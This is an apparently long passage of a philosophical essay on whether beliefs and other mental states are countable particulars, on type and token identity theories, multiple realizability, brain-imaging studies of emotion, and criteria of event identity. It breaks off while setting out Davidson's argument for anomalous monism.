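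Medicine seems to offer a counterexample. If a patient tests positive in March and again in June, doctors can sometimes tell from the microbe's genes whether the old infection has come back or she has caught a new one. People could not draw that distinction when they knew only that she was ill both times. Neuroscientists may one day find a way to draw a similar distinction for beliefs. Marcus could reply that the doctors are tracking populations of microbes, which are not states, and that neuroscientists would likewise be tracking structures in the brain. I think this reply works for the word "state", but future scientists might still have good reason to use the word "belief" for something countable.

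### Tropes and facts

Some metaphysicians hold that properties are particulars, called "tropes". On their view, two white cars of the same shade have two whitenesses, one each. If there are tropes, the sister's believing could be one trope and her mother's another.

Marcus answers that tropes are just token states under another name, so his arguments apply to them too. Suppose a car stays white for a day. It may have had one whiteness all day, a new one at every moment, or two that alternated. He sees no principled way to choose between these descriptions. A trope theorist could stipulate that a single whiteness lasts as long as the car stays white, but this is the same kind of stipulation as in the case of the unbroken belief.

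Marcus also argues that tropes would not help a defender of token identity. A trope is an instance of a property, and that property is part of what makes it the trope it is. An instance of whiteness can't be an instance of blueness, because white and blue are different colours. So an instance of a mental property could be an instance of a physical property only if the two properties were the same, which defenders of token identity wanted to avoid claiming. Jonathan Bennett tried to get round this by combining a mental trope with a physical one into a larger trope that is both mental and physical. Marcus replies that the mental component is still not identical with anything physical.

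Another suggestion is that a token state is a fact, such as the fact that the sister trusts her brother. Marcus doubts that states are facts or that facts are particulars, but his main objection is that a fact can't be of two quite different kinds at once, as token identity requires. One event might be both a decision and a discharge of nerve cells, but a simple fact consists of one thing's having one property, so a different property makes a different fact. Someone might insist that a person's having a mental property can be the same as her having a different, physical one. Marcus says he doesn't understand this claim and leaves a full discussion for another occasion. His argument about facts is therefore less complete than the others, and a physicalist who thinks she understands the claim can still defend it.

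### Two beliefs and two fears

An obvious objection to Marcus is that English speakers count beliefs and fears all the time. Sutton and Filip, in *Making a statement*, studied how nouns of this kind behave in English and Czech. One of their tests uses verbs that add little meaning. "Alex had that belief" can report Alex's state, and "Alex made that claim" can report what Alex did, but "Alex had that boat" reports only possession. They then checked which time phrases fit. "Alex had that belief for five years" is fine and "Alex had that belief three times" is odd, so "belief" behaves like words for states. "Hope" does too, and they class "fear" with them.

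Sutton and Filip also find that the noun "belief" is ambiguous. It can mean the state of believing or the thing believed. The first sense might seem to help Marcus's opponents, but "belief" is an ordinary count noun only in the second. Alex can have two beliefs, that Cal's birthday is tomorrow and that Dom's is on Friday, because he believes two things. "Alex and Billie's two beliefs that Cal's birthday is tomorrow" is strained, though it can just about mean one belief each. "Alex's two beliefs that Cal's birthday is tomorrow" makes no sense.

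"Allegation" behaves differently. If Alex and Billie each alleged at exactly 2:03 that Cal lied, we can easily count two allegations, one event per speaker, though both alleged the same thing. The phrase "Alex's two fears of spiders and long flights" is understandable but slightly odd, and Sutton and Filip explain "fear" here as an uncountable noun that the context makes countable.

These findings largely support Marcus. They also correct Mourelatos, who had not allowed for the two meanings of "belief". But they are findings about language. The theory behind them includes states among the things that nouns can denote, and it allows states to be counted, with some strain, as one for each person who has them, though Marcus would say that this is counting people.

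The ambiguity also bears on an argument from truth. In *Truth in the World*, Odland (2024) argues that the basic bearers of truth are concrete, particular representations, with token beliefs as a leading example. If there were no token beliefs, they could not be what is true. But we can say the sister is right without mentioning token beliefs. J. L. Austin suggested that a man holds a true belief when what he believes is true. A state of believing need not itself be true just because we use something true to say which state it is, just as a child's being seven years old isn't prime because the number seven is. So "her belief is true" is weak evidence for token beliefs, though Odland may have other grounds for wanting concrete truth-bearers.

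### Hidden states in belief reports

Davidson gave another reason for accepting particulars that a sentence does not openly mention. "Mary crossed the street briskly" implies "Mary crossed the street". He explained this by reading the longer sentence as "There was an event that was a crossing of the street by Mary and was brisk", which implies the same sentence without "and was brisk". If belief reports work the same way, they imply that there is a state that is a believing by someone, so their logic gives a reason to accept token states after all.

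Linguists disagree about whether sentences about states contain a hidden reference to a state. Graham Katz holds that they do not. He notes that we can say "John saw Maria perform the song" but not "John saw Mary own a car", and suggests that the second sentence fails because there is no state for "see" to apply to. Valentine Hacquard holds that every report of an attitude describes an event or state.

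Hegarty (2011), in *Two Types of Belief Report*, takes a middle position. He holds that some reports describe only how the world might be as far as the believer is concerned. "Sam believes that the President will resign" is true if the President resigns in most of the possibilities that fit Sam's outlook, and "Sam is sure that he will" is true if he resigns in all of them. On this reading, neither report mentions a state that Sam is in.

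According to Hegarty, other reports do introduce a state. If someone tells us that Alex believes that Mary murdered Bill, we can reply "That began last March" or "The pathologist's report will put a stop to that". The same replies are odd after "Mary owns the car". Hegarty also considers a man who arrogantly believes he is the greatest novelist alive but always behaves humbly. The man's arrogance lies in his believing this, so it isn't enough to say that he has the belief and is also arrogant. Hegarty proposes that the arrogance relates the man to his state of belief.

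This is probably the best linguistic evidence against Marcus, who mentions the general line of argument only in a note. He says there that he thinks it is wrong, and that Terence Parsons, who favours hidden states, admits the evidence for them is less than compelling. Hegarty also says that a belief state's content would make it the state it is. That would distinguish Alex's belief about Mary from his belief about the weather, but not a belief that lasts from a duplicate that replaces it, since the two would have the same content. So even if "that" in "That began last March" refers to a state, we do not yet know how to count such states.

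### Is believing something a person does?

Marcus and Steward reject token states but still treat believing as a state that people are in. Matthew Boyle and Pamela Hieronymi think that even calling belief a state can make the believer seem too passive. Unlike a headache, a belief is something we ask people to give reasons for, and we expect them to change their minds if those reasons turn out to be bad.

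In "Active Belief" (2009), Boyle argues that if beliefs were only the stored results of past judgements, we would be responsible for them as we are for a bicycle, which we can keep in good order but which is not our doing. He concludes that believing is a lasting act of assent. In "Believing at Will" (2009), Hieronymi says that a belief is a person's present view of how things are, not something set up and left to run like an automatic out-of-office reply. She concludes that believing is an activity done for reasons, though one that is never finished.

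Kieran Setiya objects that Hieronymi confuses believing something with coming to believe it, and she answers that she distrusts the distinction. Another problem is that "believe" is not normally used in the continuous tense. Boyle replies that believing is an activity "in stasis", which need not involve any change. There may be such activities. A man holding a ladder steady is doing something, even though nothing changes. But he has to keep doing it, and he can't do it in his sleep. The sister went on believing while she slept, and she doesn't seem to have had to keep doing anything.

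Calling belief an activity would not explain why we are responsible for it. Digestion is an activity of the body, but nobody has to give reasons for digesting. Boyle would still need to show why believing is the person's own doing, which is what the idea of activity was supposed to explain.

Distinguishing levels of ability allows a compromise. A baby can learn to swim. A woman who has learned can swim even while sitting on a sofa, and she uses that ability when she swims. Her ability to swim is a state, but it is also what her capacity to learn has developed into. Belief could likewise be a state in which a person's ability to reason has taken a definite form, and which shows when she infers or acts. Belief would then belong to reason without being an activity, though people might not be as directly responsible for their beliefs as Boyle wants.

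If Marcus is right, both sides of the dispute also began by wrongly assuming that a belief is an item. The bicycle comparison assumes this, and so does the view that a belief is an act, since we can count acts. Believing may instead be like owning. A farmer who owns forty sheep has forty possessions, but it would be strange to ask whether there are forty ownings or only one. She can look after her sheep without there being any ownings to look after. If so, a person who reconsiders what she believes is thinking about her brother or the weather, not tending something inside her. Boyle is right that beliefs aren't like bicycles, but it doesn't follow that they are acts.

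P. M. S. Hacker, a leading commentator on Wittgenstein, denies that belief is a mental state. In "Davidson on the Ontology and Logic of Belief" (1998) he criticises Davidson for treating it as one. For Hacker, mental states are conditions that sleep or distraction can interrupt, such as being cheerful, anxious or in pain, and belief can't be interrupted in this way. This fits Wittgenstein's contrast between continuous pain and understanding a word, but belief still qualifies as a state in the broader sense that Wittgenstein also allowed. Hacker's point is a reason not to expect a belief to resemble a mood, but something about the sister's brain could still have made it true, while she slept on the train, that she believed her brother honest.

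## Are kinds of mental state the same as kinds of brain state?

According to type identity theory, believing that the brother is honest is the same general condition as some condition of the brain, and pangs are a kind of brain event. This could be true even if there are no token states. The modern form of the theory dates from the 1950s, when its defenders applied it to sensations but not to belief.

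### Sensations as brain processes

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place had little doubt that Ryle and Wittgenstein were right to treat knowing, believing, wanting and intending as dispositions to behave. Pains, twinges, dreams and mental images seemed to resist that treatment, because someone who reports a twinge seems to be reporting something going on inside them. Place proposed that this is a brain process. His theory therefore covered the sister's pang but not her trust in her brother.

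Many philosophers at the time thought they could rule this out without looking at a brain. They argued that "pang" doesn't mean "discharge of nerve cells", and that there is no contradiction in saying that a man is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. Place replied that they had confused two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we have to look at the table to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true, even though the table and the packing case are one object. Place meant the second use, which he called the "is" of composition.

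He also explained why the mistake is tempting. When two descriptions are logically independent, they usually do pick out different things. The exceptions tend to be cases where we can't make both observations at once. A cloud looks like a fleecy mass from a distance and a fog of droplets from inside, but we still take it to be one thing. Pain and brain activity could be another such case, since we find out about them in entirely different ways.

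But the packing case is a single table and the claim about consciousness is general, so Place's main example was lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. Correlation alone can't establish such an identity. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but we infer that one causes the other, not that they are the same. The theory of electric charges directly explains why observers report a flash of lightning. Place thought brain research would likewise have to explain why people describe their experiences as they do. This demanding test is useful to keep in mind when reading brain-scan studies.

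J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, stated the theory more strictly. He argued that sensations are brain processes, not merely correlated with them, because a thing can't be correlated with itself. He then answered eight objections, several of which depend on the difference between what a word means and what it refers to. One is that aches can't be brain processes, because a peasant who has never heard of neurophysiology can describe his aches. Smart replied that the peasant can also talk about lightning without knowing that it is electrical. Another is that a yellowish-orange after-image can't be a brain process, because a surgeon would find nothing of that colour in the skull. Smart answered that the brain process is the experience of having the image, and that this experience isn't yellowish-orange either.

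Smart was least sure of his answer to an objection he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Even if an ache and a brain process are a single process, we still need some feature by which we recognise it as an ache, and that feature might be non-physical. Smart replied that reports of sensations are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in him which is like what goes on when he really sees an orange in good light. This leaves open whether what is going on is physical, just as "someone is in the room" leaves open whether it is the doctor.

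Smart admitted that this works only if we can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, which Smart wrote himself, reports a further difficulty from David Chalmers. Either "something is going on" covers any process at all, including the man's heartbeat, which is far too broad, or it covers only experiences and is no longer neutral. Smart replies that the heart beats at other times too, so its beating is not *typically* what goes on when someone sees an orange. This answers the point about the heartbeat, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that to report an ache is to say something about how it feels.

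Even if all the replies succeed, they show only that sensations could be brain processes. Smart argued that they are because this is the simpler view. If sensations were something extra, there would have to be basic laws of nature linking them to arrangements of billions of nerve cells, and no other basic law is like that. He compared the rival view, that sensations are non-physical by-products of the brain, to the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that the earth was created about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No observation could refute Gosse's theory, but it left millions of facts unexplained. Smart likewise thought that no experiment could decide between his own view and its rival.

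### The argument from causal roles

The American philosopher David Lewis thought there was a better reason to accept the identity theory than its simplicity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he starts with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. By definition, being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes and that typically lets the lock open when someone pulls it. If we take the lock apart, we find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. This follows from the definition and what we found inside the lock, so we don't need to argue that it is the simplest hypothesis.

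Lewis's argument about experiences has the same form:

1. Each kind of experience is, by definition, the state with a certain causal role, that is, with certain typical causes and effects.
2. These effects include bodily movements, which are physical, and nothing non-physical is ever needed to explain a physical occurrence.
3. So the states that have these causal roles are physical.
4. The only physical states that could plausibly have them are states of the nervous system.
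5. So each kind of experience is a kind of state of the nervous system.

Some dualists hold that the brain causes experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. The first premise makes this view contradictory, since on Lewis's definition nothing without effects on behaviour could be a pain. These dualists will answer that we know what pain is from having it and then discover what it causes. Lewis doesn't claim to prove the premise. He says that it keeps what was right in behaviourism, that pain and wincing are somehow connected in meaning, and also allows for the perfect actor who feels nothing and the paralysed man who can't show what he feels.

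The second premise is an assumption about what science will show, but a weaker one than materialism. It allows nonphysical things to exist, provided that they have no physical effects. The fourth is a claim about what researchers have found so far, and Lewis admitted that they were far from showing in detail which neural states have which roles.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained how we can define many mental states at once, even though each has others among its causes and effects. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X fired three shots, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard of X, Y or Z before. If we write the whole story as T[X, Y, Z], we can replace the names with variables:

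∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is called a Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and it means that there are three people of whom the story is true. "X", "Y" and "Z" then mean the first, second and third members of the only trio that fits. If the police establish that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit and that nobody else does, they have found out who X, Y and Z are without having to make a further decision.

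Lewis treats everyday psychology like the detective's story. It consists of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour affect one another, and "pain", "belief" and "desire" name whatever fits these platitudes. The fit needn't be perfect, just as the detective may be wrong about when Y went to the attic. But if nothing in us came close to fitting the platitudes about belief, the word "belief" would name nothing.

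The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong arrived at the same argument independently in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He took a mental state to be primarily a state of a person that is apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. He applied this account to beliefs and desires as well as sensations, and philosophers of mind divided into camps only then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*. Lewis had said in 1966 that his own argument was compatible with a dispositional account of mental states other than experiences. Smart came to accept Armstrong's view, but Place never did. Place thought a belief is no more a part of the brain than a car's horsepower is a part of the engine.

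Smart's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the extension to belief with a pilotless aeroplane that is to fly from Melbourne to Sydney. Its designers have to give it something like a map of south-eastern Australia, which functions as a belief, and something like the instruction to go to Sydney, which functions as a desire. If wind blows the aeroplane off course, the two together bring it back. The map is a lasting feature of the machine rather than an event during the flight.

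So an identity theorist who accepts that belief is a state should match it with something equally lasting, such as a pattern of connections between nerve cells, and not with a kind of firing. Lewis said he would not distinguish strictly between processes, events and states. His argument still holds, since a lasting condition of the brain can have typical causes and effects, just as the lined-up slots do. He also said in a footnote that by "experiences" and "states" he generally meant universals, not individual instances, so his conclusion doesn't depend on there being token states.

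### Octopuses and money

If a kind of mental state is the same thing as a kind of brain state, neither can occur without the other. Hill (2019) says in *Mind, identity theory of* that the relation between them must be one to one. The best-known objection to this view, called type identity, is that the relation is one to many, because creatures with very different brains can be in the same mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

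The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the objection in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). Someone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find one physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam conceded that the same state might have evolved more than once, as similar eyes did in octopuses and mammals. But the theory has to hold for every kind of psychological state, so it fails if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but the physical state that goes with hunger differs between them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone would find such a case.

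In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor based a more general argument on how sciences classify things. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics is about the things on that list. Economists still find regularities in payments. Fodor argued that psychology is probably similar, and that good generalizations could hold for a psychological kind even though the physical events that belong to it have nothing physically important in common. He thought that even a single nervous system may achieve the same psychological result through different neural processes.

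The example shows that a science can have kinds which physics lacks. It is less clear that pain is like money. A dollar bill is money because of how people treat it, so its material hardly matters. But the sister's pang would be a pang even if nobody treated it as one. Fodor's claim about psychology therefore needs evidence from psychology and brain science, and there was little such evidence in 1974.

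### Identities for a species

Lewis thought Putnam had attacked a claim that no sensible identity theorist needs to make. For a cylindrical combination lock, being unlocked is having its slots lined up. A padlock that opens with a key has no slotted discs, but that doesn't cast doubt on what we found in the bicycle lock. In 1972 Lewis wrote that we might identify mental states with neural states in general, for a species, or for a single person. Pain could be one thing in humans and another in octopuses. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he even allows that currents in a silicon chip, or a huge collection of beer cans, might have occupied the role of a mental state.

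An obvious objection is that people and octopuses in pain then seem to have nothing in common. Lewis can answer that they do, because he distinguishes pain from the attribute of being in pain. Pain is the state that plays a certain causal role. Being in pain is being in *whatever* state plays that role, and a human and an octopus can share that attribute. Smart's encyclopedia entry compares this to brittleness. Glass and biscuits are both brittle because each has some property that explains why it breaks, though the properties may differ.

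A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causal roles without identifying them with the states that play those roles, could accept nearly all of this and use the word "pain" for the shared attribute. The two sides may differ mainly over a word here, but the choice matters for causation. The alignment of the bicycle lock's slots is what lets it open. If pain is the shared attribute rather than the state that plays the role, it isn't obvious that pain itself makes anyone wince.

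The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended restricted identities in a different way, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists found the same property in a thousand pieces of jade, but every piece happened to be jadeite. They would have learned nothing about nephrite. Kim argued that if pain is as physically varied as Fodor says, we can't learn anything about octopus pain by studying human pain, and "pain" isn't a single scientific kind at all. That would leave a set of local kinds, each tied to a type of brain structure, and each of these could be identical with a physical kind. Fodor answered that psychologists do find generalizations that hold across different physical make-ups, and that this is something to explain, not to rule out in advance. Whether they find many that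 cover both humans and octopuses is a factual question, and the answer could differ from one mental kind to another.

Once the theory is restricted, there is no obvious place to stop. No two human brains are exactly alike, and one person's brain changes over a lifetime. If the theory covers only what pain is for one woman on one Monday, it is no longer about kinds, and only token identity is left. Smart thinks we should expect degrees of similarity. His toothache today is probably very like his toothache yesterday, fairly like his wife's and somewhat like his cat's. He compares them to box hedges clipped into peacocks, which have the same shape from the path but different arrangements of twigs inside.

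### How alike two states have to be

Putnam's argument may depend on describing minds coarsely and brains in fine detail, as William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). When philosophers say that octopuses and people both get hungry, they ignore great differences in how the two behave when hungry, yet they count any difference in brain tissue or chemistry as a difference in kind. Describing both hunger and brains in fine detail might reveal different kinds of hunger in different kinds of brain, while describing both coarsely might reveal one kind of each.

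Bechtel and Mundale add that brain scientists don't classify as finely as the argument requires. These scientists identify corresponding areas in the brains of different species, and much of what they know about human vision comes from monkeys. That would be a strange way to work if each species had its own unrelated kinds of brain state. But monkeys are much more closely related to us than octopuses are, so the evidence from monkeys supports identities that cover all primates, and perhaps all mammals, without showing that any coarse description of a brain would also cover an octopus.

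Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set four conditions for a genuine case of multiple realization. First, two things must belong to the same kind in one science, say psychology. Second, they must belong to different kinds in another, say neuroscience. Third, the features that lead neuroscientists to separate them must be among those that lead psychologists to group them together. Fourth, the neural difference must not simply correspond to a difference that psychologists already recognise between members of that kind.

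Corkscrews illustrate the third condition. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two ways of being a corkscrew, because colour does nothing to get a cork out. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two side levers are a better case, since they pull corks by different means. Likewise, a difference in brain tissue counts only if it is a difference in how the tissue does the psychological job.

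By this standard, some famous evidence that different kinds of brain tissue can support the same kind of mental state looks weaker. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the brain that normally deals with sound. This auditory cortex came to respond to visual patterns, and the ferrets could use it to see. But it had also developed some of the organization of normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. The rewired tissue therefore did the same job only to the extent that it had become similar to visual cortex.

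Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realization is much rarer than philosophers have assumed, though they don't rule it out. Under their conditions, identity theorists also can't assume that two brains have a common description just because nobody has shown otherwise. Hill concludes that the question is still open. The octopus is currently weak evidence for either side, because researchers know too little about what octopuses feel and which features of their brains matter for it. Human emotions are a better test, because people can report what they feel while a machine records their brain activity.

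### Looking for fear and anger in the brain

Emotions would map onto the brain most simply if each had its own region. Psychologists had proposed, for example, that fear was located in the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each side of the brain, and disgust in the insula, a fold of the cortex. In *The Brain Basis of Emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager, Kober and colleagues tested such proposals by combining published brain-imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Their co-author Lisa Feldman Barrett later gave the total as nearly a hundred studies with nearly 1,300 participants. The researchers checked whether each small volume of the brain was active more often than chance would predict during a given emotion, and whether it was active only during that emotion.

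Studies have found little evidence that each emotion is paired with its own brain region. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett reports that amygdala activity rose in only about a quarter of the studies in which people felt fear, and in about 40 per cent of those in which they looked at signs of fear in others. It also rose in studies of the other four emotions. *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (Feinstein et al., 2013) reports that three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides all panicked when they inhaled air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. So at least one kind of intense fear can occur without a working amygdala.

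This counts against identifying fear with activity in a single region, but type identity doesn't require that. A kind of brain process could be a pattern spread across many regions. An average taken region by region can miss such patterns, so researchers began to train computer programs, called decoders or classifiers, to recognise them. They train the programs on scans labelled with an emotion, then test them on new scans.

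In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) scanned ten actors, who are practised at producing emotions on cue, while they made themselves feel nine emotions, including envy, pride and shame. A computer program then ranked the nine from most to least likely for each new scan. Its score could run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. When trained on other scans of the same actor, the program scored 0.84, which puts the right emotion a little below second place on average. When trained only on the other actors, it scored about 0.7, which is between third and fourth place. So the actors' brain activity had something in common, but the program did clearly better when trained on the same person.

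A much larger analysis used results from 148 studies with 2,159 participants. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) trained a statistical model to identify which of five emotions a study had been about. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, though its accuracy ranged from 43 to 86 per cent depending on the emotion. Each emotion had its own typical pattern across several brain systems. This result is compatible with the 2012 analysis, which Wager and Barrett had both worked on, because an emotion can lack a region of its own and still have a typical pattern. But the model classified whole studies, each of which summarises many people, so its accuracy doesn't show that the fear pattern was present in each person who felt afraid.

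### What a decoder can show

If a future decoder were right every time, it would show that brain activity differs systematically between fear and anger. That would be strong evidence against the view that the two leave no distinct trace in the brain. It would not show that fear *is* the pattern, because the decoder might be detecting a cause of the fear or one of its effects, such as a change in breathing. By Place's test, the pattern would have to explain why the person reports being afraid. By Lewis's, it would have to play the causal role of fear, so that threats cause it and it causes the urge to flee. To establish this, researchers would need to change the activity and see what happens to the fear.

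A decoder can also succeed when the cases it groups together share no single pattern. A program that learns to tell games from other activities in photographs may rely on footballs in some pictures and chessboards in others, even if all games share no visible feature. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions* (Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett, 2017) makes the related objection that the pattern a classifier extracts is a statistical summary and need not occur in any actual case, just as no family has the average number of children.

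A further difficulty is that researchers supply the labels. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches to Emotion Categorization in the Human Brain, Body, and Subjective Experience*, compared programs trained on labelled data with programs that sorted the same data into groups without labels. The groups found without labels did not reliably match the emotion words. So a decoder's success with "fear" doesn't show that a brain scientist who had never heard the word would have any reason to group those cases together.

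Failure would not settle the matter either, because the scanners used in most of these studies measure changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of nerve cells, and each point in the image covers a great many cells over a second or more. Two kinds of activity could differ in timing or wiring and still look the same in the image. The studies also concern brief episodes, such as a few seconds of fear during a film. They provide very little evidence about the sister's winter of sadness and none about what it is to believe that someone is honest.

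A recent experiment bears on Fodor's suggestion about a single nervous system. In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) showed 21 people clips of about twenty seconds of spiders, heights or social encounters, and asked after each clip how afraid they had been. Many brain areas carried information about how much fear a person felt, but in the large majority of them, the activity that predicted fear in one situation did not predict it in the others. The study was small and used one method of measurement, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, it will be hard to defend an identity theory that equates fear with one local pattern of brain activity, even if the theory covers only humans.

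She could split the kind further, and identify fear of heights with one sort of activity and fear of spiders with another. People describe these fears differently, so a finer description of the mind might match a finer description of the brain here. Or the fears might share a pattern across the whole brain that a search through small areas would miss. But if people whose fears feel alike differ in brain activity at every level that helps to explain the fear, that would be multiple realization by Polger and Shapiro's standard, and we would have found it without comparing humans with octopuses.

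## Is each mental event a physical event even if the kinds do not match?

Someone who doubts that kinds of fear match kinds of brain activity can still accept token identity, the view that every individual fear is an individual physical event. On this view, fear could involve different kinds of brain activity in octopuses and humans. But token identity depends on what makes an event described in one way the same event as one described in another, and philosophers disagree about that.

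### One event under two descriptions

Sir Walter Scott wrote *Waverley*, so the death of Scott and the death of the author of *Waverley* were one death. Nothing so simple connects a pang with a discharge of nerve cells. Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), reprints a paper of 1969 in which he proposed a general test. Events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and exactly the same effects. With x, y and z standing for events:

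x = y if and only if, for every z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z)

Davidson thought this explained why we so often pick out events by their causes and effects, as when we call a stabbing a killing. He also thought it was the most useful test for pain. The best evidence that someone's pain was a certain change in her nervous system would be evidence that the two had the same causes and effects. Mellor mentions this test for headaches.

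Davidson saw that his criterion looks circular, and answered that no identity sign appears on its right-hand side. The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that causes and effects are themselves events, so anyone who applies the test must already be able to tell whether two causes, or two effects, are the same event. Suppose that the pang made the sister wince, and that the discharge made muscles in her face contract. The pang and the discharge have the same effect only if the wince is the contraction. But by the same test, the wince is the contraction only if the two have the same cause, which depends on whether the pang is the discharge. Someone who believes there is one series of events here and someone who believes there are two parallel series can both apply the test and find their view confirmed.

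In a 1985 reply to Quine, Davidson agreed that the criterion was unsatisfactory and abandoned it. He accepted Quine's alternative that events are identical if they occupy the same place at the same time.

In 1969 he had considered identifying events by their place and time, but hesitated because of the example of a metal ball that gets warmer and turns through 35 degrees during the same minute. Both changes affect the whole ball for the whole minute, so they are one event by this criterion, though most people would count two. In *What Events Are*, Bennett raises the same difficulty about a cannonball that spins as it flies over a city wall, since its journey and its rotation seem to be different events.

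Davidson suggested how the ball's warming and its turning could be one event. Perhaps each is just the sum of the motions of the ball's particles during that minute. We would then be describing the same event in one way when we care about temperature and in another when we care about position. We can't use the causal test to decide whether he is right. A flame seems to have caused the warming and a push the turning, which suggests two events. But if there was only one event, the flame and the push were both among its causes.

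The criterion of place and time doesn't help much with the pang either. Davidson said that we locate a mental event by locating the person, and rarely need to be more exact. He took an event's exact location to be the location of the smallest part of the thing whose change is identical with the event. So we would have to know which change in the sister's brain, if any, was the pang before we could say where in her brain it took place. The criterion may also count too few events. If the nerve cells warmed slightly while they fired, and the firing was the pang, the criterion would make the warming the pang too.

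### An object, a property and a time

Kim (1976), in *Events as Property Exemplifications*, takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time. He writes it as [x, P, t], where x is the object, P the property and t the time. All three have to match if two events are to be one:

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′

On this account, the ball's warming is [the ball, getting warmer, that minute] and its turning is [the ball, turning, that minute]. The ball and the minute are the same, but getting warmer is a different property from turning, since a kettle can get warmer without turning. So there were two events, regardless of what the particles were doing.

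The same reasoning applies to the sister. Her pang is [the sister, feeling a pang, 10.05], and the event in her brain is [the sister, having discharge D, 10.05]. These are one event only if feeling a pang and having discharge D are one property, which is what type identity theorists claim. So token identity doesn't help someone who adopted it because the kinds don't match. Marcus's argument about tropes led to the same result. Kim accepted the consequence. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson quotes him as saying that any conceivable observation that confirmed or refuted the identity of pain with a brain state would also confirm or refute the correlation between them.

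Kim distinguishes the property that makes up an event from the properties the event has. In his example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brutus's stabbing of Caesar took place in Rome and caused grief in Calpurnia. These are properties of the stabbing, whereas the property that makes it up is a property of Brutus. A pang might likewise have physical properties, such as taking place in the brain, but it would still be a different event from the discharge, because a different property makes up the discharge.

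A drawback of Kim's account is that it implies a very large number of events. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, and Kim counts the killing and the stabbing as two events. Davidson objects that once Brutus had stabbed Caesar, he had no other action left to perform. Kim pointed out that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar is different from explaining why he stabbed him. That is true, but Davidson replies that explanations depend on how we describe things. Explaining why Scott died is not necessarily explaining why the author of *Waverley* died, though even Kim doesn't think there were two deaths.

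In *Précis of Events and their Names*, Bennett accepts Kim's view that events are instances of properties but denies that this commits anyone to Kim's way of counting them. If a sparrow falls irregularly in a gusty wind, the fact that it falls is different from the fact that it falls irregularly, but there is only one fall, and its irregularity is one of its features. On this view, one could say that "the sparrow's fall" names an instance of some richer property that the phrase only partly describes. Bennett's larger trope, which is both mental and physical, would be an instance of this sort, and Marcus's objection to it still applies.

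Baron-Schmitt (2020) describes events as having features of both things and facts. Davidson's events are more like things, because one thing can be described in many ways, while Kim's are more like facts, because each further property adds another fact. Davidson's view is closer to how people count events such as strolls and stabbings. On his view, a mental description and a physical one could pick out the same event even though the kinds don't match. Davidson thought he could establish whether they ever do without studying the brain.

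### Davidson's argument

Many earlier identity theorists thought that only a discovered correlation between kinds could support the claim that a particular pain was a particular brain event. Davidson argued almost the reverse, that mental events must be physical *because* no exact laws connect the mental with the physical. His argument in *Mental Events* has three premises:

1. Interaction: at least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
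2. Cause and law: whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. Anomalism: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson uses the sinking of the *Bismarck* to illustrate how mental events interact with physical ones. If someone sank the ship, then perceptions, calculations and decisions played a causal part in sinking it. Physical events also cause mental ones. When a man sees a ship approaching, the approaching ship has caused him to come to believe that one is approaching.

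A law is strict if it has no exceptions that could be explained by a condition it leaves out. "Struck matches light" is not strict, because damp matches don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, a strict law can still be probabilistic. If a law gives an effect a 90 per cent probability and the effect doesn't occur, the law is still strict as long as no further condition would explain the failure.

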